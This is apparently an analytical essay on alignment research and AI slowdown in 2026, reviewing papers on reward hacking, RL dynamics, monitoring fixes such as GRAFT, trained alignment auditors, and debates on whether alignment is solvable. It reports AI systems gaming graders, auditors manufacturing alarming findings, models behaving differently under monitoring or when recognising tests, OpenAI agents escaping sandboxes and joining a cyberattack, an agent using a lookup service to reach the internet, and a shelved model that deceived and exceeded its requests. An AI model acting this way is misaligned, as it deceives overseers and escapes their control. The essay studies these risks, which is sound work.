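Until recently, researchers mostly relied on verbal arguments about which traits training would encourage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favour strategies that work in many settings. Working out what a grader rewards is useful across tasks, unlike a trick that works on only one type of coding test. If this is correct, adding new kinds of tasks to reduce narrow bad habits could encourage reward-seeking.

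*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation implies that a trait spreads when it correlates with success, even if it doesn't cause it. For example, if a model's most careful answers also happen to be its most boastful, rewarding care will make it more boastful. The paper first describes an artificial system simple enough for exact calculation, in which the researchers kept the reward the same and varied how common a trait was and how closely it correlated with good answers. Traits that correlated with good answers spread and those that correlated with bad ones declined, almost exactly as the equation predicted. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

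*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses similar mathematics to make forecasts before RL begins. The developers measure how common a behaviour is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. If *p* is the share of answers that show the behaviour, its log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the standard form of the theory, a behaviour's log-odds rise at a steady rate that depends on its advantage. A behaviour found in 1% of answers has log-odds of about −4.6, and one found in 0.01% has about −9.2. With the same advantage, the rarer behaviour needs twice as much training to reach half of all answers.

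The developers fitted the one free constant in their equations to a single training run. They predicted how much each component of the reward would improve across 318 runs, and their predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. They also used the same constant to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward schemes.

This is among the most encouraging results of 2026, because it could let developers reject a bad reward scheme before training a model on it. However, they first have to identify the misbehaviour, and the model has to show it often enough before training for them to measure it. They cannot measure the starting rate of a strategy that the model cannot yet carry out, which is the kind of strategy that Soares's sharp left turn is about.

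### Fixes for small models

Another promising result concerns cheating that developers fail to notice. If they penalise every cheat they catch, only the ones they miss still earn a reward, so a model may learn to cheat more subtly. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRAFT, that avoids this. When a monitor flags a cheat, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers delete those parameters when training ends. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor could not detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

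According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help people study what goes on inside models, but one of their objections to using it for alignment research is that people who can see a problem may still have no way to fix it. GRAFT shows, in a very modest setting, that researchers can sometimes fix a problem they see only part of.

AI already does some alignment work. Developers increasingly use AI auditors, models that question a new model in many invented situations and look for worrying behaviour. Many of these situations are unrealistic, and existing auditors largely fail against models trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train a better auditor in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They hid a behaviour in each target model's instructions and rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for investigating well.

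The first two reward schemes failed. One rewarded findings that sounded alarming, and the other scored each investigation of a planted behaviour as a success or a failure. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target, and devoted half the training to targets with nothing planted in them, to reduce false alarms. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. It scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms, and its investigations became about as realistic as the stronger model's.

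The newest released models also do fairly well in their developers' own tests. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its safety monitoring in situations designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

### Research that a machine can check

Optimists can point to mathematics, where AI recently became far more productive than most people expected. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Perhaps laboratories could apply as much research labour to alignment.

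But mathematics has a reliable checker. It gives a model in training a score that is very hard to fake, and it later lets people rely on a proof that none of them fully understands. No program can take an AI system and report whether it will do what its developers intend. Without such a check, training can go wrong. Under Rosu and Wang's failed reward schemes, for example, the auditor learned to produce something that merely looked like research.

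Researchers have some partial ways to check alignment work, and they can build more. Rosu and Wang knew which behaviour they had planted, so they could tell whether an auditor had found it. Højmark and colleagues knew whom they had trained their models to please. AI systems could do a huge amount of work on problems of this kind. But an auditor may become very good at finding planted behaviours without becoming equally good at finding those that arise by accident.

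Mathematicians might also state parts of the problem precisely enough to prove things about them. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose advisory panel includes the mathematician Gowers. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains Tsimerman's reasoning that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. But Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

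AI that proves theorems well could help with such work, but Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. A laboratory's proof that its system would never deceive a user would be worth little if the definition of deception left out misleading omissions, and a person would have to notice that gap.

The parts of the work that need human evaluation also limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If AI did a share *a* of alignment research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. That limit is 2.5 times with 60% of the work automated and ten times with 90%, and more computing power would not raise either figure. Google describes a similar pattern in AI research generally. Its October 2026 report finds that AI is automating some components of the work, but that humans remain involved and the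 process as a whole is not accelerating significantly.

### Risk estimates from alignment researchers

Some leading alignment researchers remain very worried. In a September 2026 post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risk low. Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

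Shendruk objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no field has a record of predicting one. These are good reasons not to treat Hubinger's figure as a measurement, but they don't suggest that the risk is lower, since the same lack of data would undermine a confident estimate of 0.1%.

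A single probability of catastrophe is also weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, an 80% chance that it is misaligned if so, and a 50% chance that a misaligned one kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. Another researcher might put the same three chances at 90%, 15% and 75%, which also gives about 10%, but the first thinks alignment will probably fail and the second thinks it will probably work. Hubinger and Christiano both know the existing methods well, and their statements show that they do not think these methods are good enough to rule out catastrophe, but not that the problem is intractable. Even Soares, who is more pessimistic than most, denies that alignment is close to impossible.

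### Whether alignment is impossible

Großmann goes further than Soares and argues that the search for a solution to alignment is misguided. Großmann claims that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where people do define it, and that solving it would not be enough to prevent serious harm.

The first claim starts from the problem that if any harmful result counts as misalignment in hindsight, the term explains every failure and nobody can test it. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. This might have been just what its users wanted, and it would be odd to call the system misaligned because transformers caused harm decades later. Researchers should therefore define the target of alignment in advance. But people disagree about values, their behaviour is an incomplete guide to what they want, and norms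 change. AI may itself change those norms, for instance by gradually making people more willing to let machines act on their own.

Other researchers have suggested aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann thinks this is more plausible but says it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. These difficulties are serious for aligning AI with human values as a whole, but they matter much less for the narrower aim of getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. Intentions can be vague too, but no one needs a theory of human values to see that a coding assistant should not break into another company's servers.

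The second claim relies partly on computer science. Großmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of some neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For sufficiently general programs, such questions are undecidable, so no method can answer all of them correctly. One result applies this to deciding whether an action will cause harm. Another shows that finitely many tests cannot generally certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

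These results rule out a universal checker, but they fall far short of showing that alignment is impossible. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers still prove that particular programs stop, often because they wrote them in a way that makes the proof easy. A laboratory would likewise need to check only one system, and might be able to design it to make checking easier. A system can also be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Großmann accepts much of this, describing the results as covering the worst case and saying that narrow alignment problems can have solutions. The paper's position is that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions, so "not solvable" in its title means something closer to "not guaranteed".

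The more practical objections concern current methods. Monitors miss things, and models behave differently when they detect monitoring. Training relies on imperfect measures of what people want, and optimizing hard for such a measure can make the real result worse. Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. In one of Großmann's examples, a model builds a secure chat program and quietly avoids flawed encryption software, and the odd workaround reveals where the flaw is. These objections show that present methods are unreliable, but most of them describe problems that better methods could reduce, as GRAFT tries to do with imperfect monitors.

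Großmann also argues that near-perfect reliability may not be enough. If a system fails once in a million tasks and people give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. How much this matters depends on how severe the failures are. Ten buggy programs a day would hardly be noticeable, but one successful attempt to take over the world would be irreversible. Failures caused by a wrong goal also aren't independent random events. A system that seeks power may behave perfectly a billion times while it is weak, and frequent use alone doesn't make a system start seeking power.

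The lack of a guarantee is more serious for superintelligence than for most technologies. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but engineers learn from each crash and improve the next design. If developers may have no chance to learn from a superintelligence's first serious failure, they need much stronger grounds for confidence beforehand. That raises the standard but doesn't show that nobody can meet it.

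The third claim is that aligned systems could still do harm together or through their effects on society. Police who patrol one area more will record more crime there, and a prediction program that learns from those records will send still more police. A small group of hackers might use individually harmless help from an AI, such as explanations of unfamiliar software, to break into a target they otherwise couldn't have breached. In one experiment that Großmann describes, researchers built organisations out of several AI agents, using models trained to follow Anthropic's ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

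If this claim is right, alignment is not sufficient for safety, and society will need good judgment even after somebody solves the technical problem. Soares also thinks alignment is not sufficient. The claim is compatible with the rejoinder that alignment is necessary.

The paper does create a difficulty for the counter-reply. Großmann criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until alignment is solved, as though a solution could be final. If "solved" means a guarantee that covers every situation, wise actors who waited for it might wait forever. They need an achievable standard, such as a risk low enough that further delay would be more dangerous than going ahead. Großmann would spend more now on monitoring AI's effects, assigning responsibility and making institutions resilient. These measures could help with the feedback loops and the hackers, but it is hard to see how they would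 stop a misaligned superintelligence.

### From present systems to superintelligence

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on tests of weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. The comparison is fair, but engineers still learn a lot from tests on Earth, and they don't launch a craft that fails them. Failures in present models are informative in the same way. If developers can't stop a model from aiming to satisfy its grader when they can inspect and retrain it at will, they have little reason to expect the same methods to work on a superintelligence. A few failures, such as confusion about the date, may disappear as models improve, but reward-seeking seems unlikely to, because working out what a grader will reward takes some ability.

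Good behaviour is harder to interpret, especially when a model can recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that treated a conflict between grader and users as a trap and sided with the users, in one case explicitly because graders would reward that. Suppose half of the models of some type are aligned and half are reward-seekers that recognise the test. If aligned models pass 95% of the time and reward-seekers pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 50% to only 51%. If reward-seekers passed just 20% of the time, a pass would raise it to 83%.

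Researchers have tried to build this better kind of test by changing a model's beliefs through training. They found no clear case of a model doubting the beliefs they had given it. It is uncertain whether this would work on a system that understood its own training much better than o3 did.

The recent advances in mathematics are also weak evidence that extraordinary mathematical ability does not bring an AI takeover with it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI that takes over the world can solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI has now helped prove it, and humans are still in charge. The evidence is weak because a system can prove theorems without being able to act in the world on its own, and the pessimists worry about systems that can do both.

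Correct forecasts would be better evidence than a clean record. If developers used each model to predict how the next would misbehave, and were right for several generations, they would have some reason to trust their prediction about the one after that. This would work best if ability grows gradually, as Kraus thinks it might. Even then, developers would eventually have to predict how a system behaves when it could successfully resist them, and they would have no earlier examples to learn from.

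## What alignment research needs from good judgment

Alignment researchers need good judgment to decide which problems to study, and somebody needs it to decide whether a solution is good enough. A shortage of judgment could therefore be part of the reason nobody has a method. This counts against the rejoinder's assumption that technical alignment and good judgment are separate ingredients, only one of which is badly missing.

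### Problems that few people notice

Wei Dai has argued for years that philosophy makes the AI transition harder than it looks. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which he posted in 2019, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways this might happen:

- People answer the questions in advance and program the answers into AI.
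- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in instead.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans.
- People halt technological progress before they colonise space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
- They build corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, and enough users care about getting the answers right.

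Wei Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. In the comments, Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which could help its overseers with philosophy. Wei Dai replied that AI might corrupt people's values before they finished the philosophy, perhaps just by asking them questions. He also expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because customers will pay more for technical ability. Shah suspected that the gap between the two might narrow, since humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves AI more room to improve on them, but he didn't trust this intuition much.

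Most of this argument is about what people should do with AI once it is aligned. Wei Dai's later work is more directly relevant to technical alignment because it concerns which problems researchers choose.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. They may deploy the AI despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Legible problems include AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or says it wants to cause human extinction. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because people tend to dismiss the examples as unreal. Dai's list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the nature of values, the chance that AI will corrupt people by giving them great power,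 and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before it can safely help with safety research.

Wei Dai worries that if leaders delay deployment only until the legible problems are solved, researchers who solve those problems bring deployment forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. It may even be better than working on the problem directly, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

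Suppose researchers are on track to solve the visible problems by 2032, but a breakthrough would let them finish by 2030. Suppose also that they have a 25% chance of solving the hidden problems by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2032. If leaders launch as soon as the visible problems are solved, the breakthrough lowers the chance of a safe launch from 40% to 25%. If leaders would launch in 2030 regardless, the breakthrough raises the chance from zero to 25%.

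The argument therefore depends on leaders being willing to wait, and several commenters doubted that they are. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected that companies under competitive pressure would deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Wei Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever safety problems do hold up deployment. This preserves his reasoning, but there may be few such problems.

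Wei Dai writes that the idea came to him while he was working out why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter answered that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the document describing its intended behaviour was poor, so improving the document would make the model safer without speeding up its release. The commenter added that problems become easier to solve once they are visible, because researchers can run experiments on them. Wei Dai also gives an objection he attributes to Paul Christiano, that aligning current models may teach researchers what they need to solve the less visible problems later.

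Some visible progress might make hidden problems worse. One commenter's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Google's accidental penalty shows how this could happen. It made a model's cheating less visible while the cheating became more common.

Wei Dai thinks MIRI's case for holding AI back relies too heavily on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might see no further reason to hold AI back, even though other serious problems remained. He suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. The harm he fears comes from leaders who are careful about known problems but complacent about unknown ones, so better judgment would prevent much of it.

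But there could always be another problem that nobody has noticed, so this reason for waiting will always apply. Leaders who took Wei Dai's advice would need some way to tell when they had searched enough. One commenter worried that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples of problems that once seemed obscure and now obviously matter.

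### Whether alignment takes philosophical skill

People also disagree about how much philosophy the research itself requires. *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, a March 2025 post by Raemon, argues that a company needs a team very good at "technical philosophy" to get safely from near-human to vastly superhuman AI. Technical philosophy here means defining abstract concepts so precisely that the definitions still work when a far more capable system acts on them.

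Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was sceptical that this takes "extreme philosophical competence". He thought people "just" need to hand over to an AI that is seriously aligned, meaning it faithfully pursues their interests on long, open-ended tasks they cannot check. That AI might need extreme philosophical skill to align its successors, but the people who built it probably would not.

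Raemon replied that this avoids the question of whether anyone can build a seriously aligned AI without that skill. Raemon was about 60% confident in an argument that no one can. Like MIRI's argument, it starts from the claim that an AI able to handle open-ended tasks will pursue goals. On this argument, the AI can slant its plans to protect those goals because people can't check them, and tools that revealed the slant might not show anyone how to fix it.

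Greenblatt then sketched how developers might do it. They would first rule out severe misalignment by studying other systems that had become misaligned, either by accident or because researchers made them so, and testing remedies on them. They would then test how the AI behaves on tasks that are hard to check. Some of these could be questions people have already spent years investigating, so developers could compare the AI's answers with earlier findings. He guessed that if developers chose at random among promising combinations of remedies, they would probably need no more than 32 tries to find one that worked.

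It is hard to know which remedy worked. Suppose that one of 32 remedies works, and that the developers' test always passes it but also passes one in ten of the others. About three of the 31 failures will then pass too, so a remedy that passes has only about a one-in-four chance of being the real solution. Greenblatt calls detecting misalignment probably the central difficulty, and says developers must make sure a remedy doesn't just make misalignment undetectable. He hopes that careful analysis of the remedies and tests will help. Raemon thinks few people have the philosophical skill this analysis requires, and that developers also need that skill to tell whether their experiments show that the next, larger system will be safe.

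By the end, Greenblatt and Raemon disagreed less than they had seemed to. Greenblatt accepted the milder claim that careful conceptual thinking might be necessary and that Anthropic's leaders might be bad at it. He gave about a 5% chance to the stronger claim that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of difficult philosophical work, though he said he would take it much more seriously if humans had to align vastly superhuman AI themselves. Raemon considered the stronger claim moderately likely and the milder one very likely. The milder claim is enough to show that technical alignment and judgment overlap, because it means researchers can't tell from experiments alone when they have succeeded.

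In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that an AI needs philosophy whenever it meets a situation unlike those in its training. It has to extend familiar concepts to the new case, much as a person extends familiar moral ideas when asking whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, so Carlsmith wants AI to do it in ways that people would endorse. He expects advanced AI to be capable of this eventually without special effort. It will be harder to ensure that the AI actually reasons this way when it decides what to do.

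Carlsmith would start with AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, then use it to help with the finer philosophical questions. He argues that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of the laboratory, and that people survive most philosophical mistakes. In his view, developers don't need to settle every question about consciousness and ethics now. Nor do they need an AI they could trust as dictator of the universe, or concepts that would survive unlimited pressure from a system trying to exploit them.

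Manipulation is the exception that worries him most. Suppose an AI adviser has a sound argument for delaying a project, but knows that a minister will accept it only if the adviser first mentions a rival the minister hates. It is unclear whether opening that way would be honest persuasion or manipulation. People have rough intuitions about such cases, but a superintelligence could influence them in ways they couldn't understand. Researchers can't leave this question until later, because the AI systems that help them with alignment may already be able to manipulate them. The same problem affects the trusted advisers that the counter-reply depends on.

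It is also hard to train AI to handle such questions well. Bentham's Bulldog observes in *Can AI do philosophy?* that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. Carlsmith notes that researchers can grade forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but they never get this kind of feedback in ethics. An AI that started out committed to honesty might even decide, after thinking about it, that honesty was misguided and begin to deceive people. Carlsmith still thinks researchers can make real progress now, mostly with the methods they would use for other conceptual work.

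### Deciding that a system is ready

Suppose a laboratory thinks its new system has a 30% chance of being aligned. It has a test that passes 95% of aligned systems and 40% of misaligned ones, and the system passes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the system is aligned:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 50%.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 285 of the 300 aligned ones and 280 of the 700 misaligned ones would pass. The laboratory knows that its system is among these 565, but only about half of them are aligned.

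Failing is much more informative. Only 15 of the 435 systems that fail are aligned, or about 3%. A laboratory that abandoned every system that failed would launch 280 misaligned systems for every 1,000 it tested, instead of 700, without knowing any more about how to align them. But if it replaced each failure with new attempts until one passed, it would launch 1,000 systems, and about 496 of them would be misaligned. How many disasters the test prevents therefore depends on what the laboratory does after a failure.

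More tests would help if the results were independent. The system would then need to pass seven equally good tests to raise the probability above 99%. But if misaligned systems pass because they recognise that somebody is testing them, they will probably pass the other six too, and the probability will stay near 50%.

The figures in the calculation also depend on judgment. Nobody can measure the 40% directly, because nobody has a set of misaligned superintelligences to test. People also start with different probabilities. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that the Anthropic leaders who think actively about misalignment considered the risk about five times smaller than he did. If one person starts with a 10% chance that a system is misaligned and another with 50%, a pass on this test lowers their estimates to about 4% and 30%.

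People who agree on the numbers may still make different decisions. Suppose a system has about a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe half the time. Launching it then carries a risk of about 25%. One company's board might go ahead because it expects a rival to launch something worse within months. Another might wait because it thinks a year of research would reduce the risk to 10%. A parliament might forbid any launch with a risk above 1%. They disagree about rivals, the prospects for research and how much risk a company may impose on everyone else, and another test of the system would not settle these questions.

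A commenter on Raemon's post expects Anthropic's decisions to depend mostly on the intuitions of its staff. A model's behaviour is often ambiguous. For example, a model that puts a security flaw into a program may have done so deliberately or by mistake. The commenter also points out that the employees who evaluate the risks own shares in the company, and that a pause of months or years could destroy it. Such incentives can influence the evaluation more easily the more ambiguous the evidence is.

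### Misuse of an aligned system

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AI could be catastrophic too. A misaligned AI much more capable than humans might take over the world, but people who controlled an aligned one could use it to do the same. They could hardly do this with an AI that ignored their instructions, so progress on alignment makes some kinds of misuse possible.

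Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that alignment necessarily increases the risk of misuse. An AI that serves the goals of six company directors may disregard everyone else's interests, but one that serves every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out. Partial alignment might also prevent a takeover without giving anyone precise control. An AI that keeps its makers' original goals is harder to use for new schemes than one that follows their changing wishes, although it may become misaligned when they change their minds.

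Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of misuse. RLHF, for example, helps whoever controls a model to shape its behaviour. A company that has trained its AI to refuse to help with a coup can retrain it to agree, and so can a thief who steals the model. Users may also find ways around the safeguards. Corrigibility, which safety researchers want because it lets people correct an AI's mistakes, also lets the wrong people redirect it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, because it doesn't directly give anyone finer control.

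They add that alignment may still be worth pursuing even if it always makes misuse more likely. Suppose that without a reliable alignment method, there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover and a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse, and that with one the chances are 5% and 15%. The total risk falls from 42% to 20%, so the method is worth having. But halving the risk of misuse would remove only one percentage point without the method, and 7.5 with it. In this example, solving alignment makes better judgment about who may control AI much more valuable.

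Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend measures such as independent risk assessments, clear legal liability and less intense races between developers, and they expect most such measures to reduce the risks of both misuse and takeover. They also make a point that supports the rejoinder. Once someone has released an AI that wants to take over suddenly and is powerful enough to do so, social conditions can do little to stop it. Misuse depends much more on those conditions, including who has access to the AI, what they want and who is watching them. But social conditions also influence whether anyone releases the dangerous AI.

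### Whose judgment it is

People who make the rejoinder can accept that alignment research takes judgment but argue that only a few researchers need it. Wiser voters or a wiser president still would not know whether a remedy had made a model honest or taught it to hide its dishonesty. If they are right, a funder who wants better alignment research should find and train better researchers instead of trying to improve public debate.

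This is a good answer for laboratory work, but researchers don't control the budget or the launch, so even good ones can't help much if the people in charge don't recognise which of them to believe. Greenblatt thinks that careful conceptual thinking matters most for how a company divides its staff and resources among safety projects, since he expects Anthropic to have little or no lead that it could use to pause. Raemon thought that some of Anthropic's researchers might be good enough at this kind of thinking, but doubted that they would convince its leaders before the next training run. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the leaders, who have to decide whom to trust among people who disagree wildly.

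The answer is much weaker on acceptable risk and misuse. Researchers may be the best people to estimate that a system has a 50% chance of being aligned, but this doesn't give them the right to accept the danger on everyone's behalf. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also count an AI's designers among the people who might misuse it, so leaving these decisions to a few experts could make misuse more likely.

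## How tractable slowing down looks

The counter-reply assumes that people who see the danger will hold back and that nobody will overtake them while they do. The conduct of laboratories and governments in 2026 is evidence about the first assumption. The second depends on whether rivals can monitor each other and how quickly a secret project could catch up.

Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one developer can practise alone from restraint that several must practise together. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by slowing down while still in front. A laboratory eight months ahead of its nearest competitor could spend up to eight months this way. A developer can also drop out of the race. It can then wait as long as it likes and publish safety research for others to use, but the companies still racing remain as dangerous. Collective restraint could reduce the danger from those companies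 too, but somebody has to organise and enforce it.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026, although its competitors had not agreed to stop. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes what led to each pause. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and then announced better security. On 20 September, another agent, which was not supposed to have internet access, found that it could reach a service that looks up web addresses and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused again. About four weeks later, in late October, the company said it had tightened security, barred internet access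 and resumed training (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The second incident was fairly mild, and OpenAI caught it quickly. According to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run where the escape happened. That run already penalised escapes of this kind, so the company planned a new one with more alignment measures.

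These pauses are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes act on a warning while its rivals carry on, but weaker evidence that it would wait for alignment. Both followed embarrassing security failures. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down at the time. The two pauses together lasted about six weeks, and OpenAI could go on selling its existing products. It required itself only to close the gap in its network controls and test the system again, which it could do in weeks. Nobody knows how to solve alignment in weeks, or can say how many years it would take.

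In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. But in the summer it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had escaped their test environments. 北京商报 reports that it then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. A company can evidently practise some restraint without having promised it. But the company decides which training is "non-essential", and the most important training may also be the most dangerous.

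### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

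This is probably the clearest recent case of a laboratory doing what the counter-reply predicts. People tested a system, disliked what they found and gave up a product they expected to sell. OpenAI lost only an improvement to its range, though, and still had new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

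How much the decision improved safety depends on what OpenAI changed in those seven weeks, which outsiders can't easily determine. If its researchers found the cause of the deception and removed it, the test worked as intended. If they adjusted the training until a model passed, they may instead have selected a model that is better at passing the test.

A company that refuses to release a model can still use it internally. Withholding a chatbot that might mislead customers removes most of the danger, but alignment researchers worry most about a laboratory using a powerful model to do its research and build the next model. A rule that covers only releases would not prevent this. Jain says OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, and the training pauses suggest that it takes this seriously.

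### A shared limit without a referee

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

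This is close to Carlsmith's idea of a standard that applies again at every new level of capability. It also supports the claim that rivalry, more than ignorance, keeps the laboratories from slowing down, since the people in charge say they would accept a limit if others did.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because laboratories can calculate it easily and compare it across models. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who replied on 4 December with an offer to collaborate, argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning,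 which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. If so, the limit could encourage the kind of training in which o3 learned to produce whatever its grader would reward.

A bad yardstick is a technical problem that researchers might fix, but the proposal has larger gaps. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to one that did not. A laboratory deciding whether to wait needs to know whether its rivals are waiting, and without inspections it would have only their word.

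### Governments that could apply the brakes

A government, unlike a company, can require every company in its territory to stop. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this. A regulator could require a safety case, a documented argument that the next system will be safe, before letting a developer continue. Governments already demand something similar for nuclear power stations and airliners. Developers could still compete and keep their methods secret from one another, as aircraft manufacturers do.

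The American government has so far refused to use its power this way. According to Condon, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown by September. That month President Donald Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. But Trump thinks the fears are overblown, and said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He described calls for a slowdown as an attempt to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China. When the two presidents discussed AI again in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

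This is serious evidence against expecting a halt soon, because the officials with the most power to impose one don't hold the belief that would motivate it. In the two-country game, a government that thinks racing adds no danger will race whatever its rival does. Supporters of the counter-reply can answer that they were describing wise actors, and that a government like this one needs better judgment. That answer is consistent, but it concedes that the officials best able to impose a halt lack that judgment.

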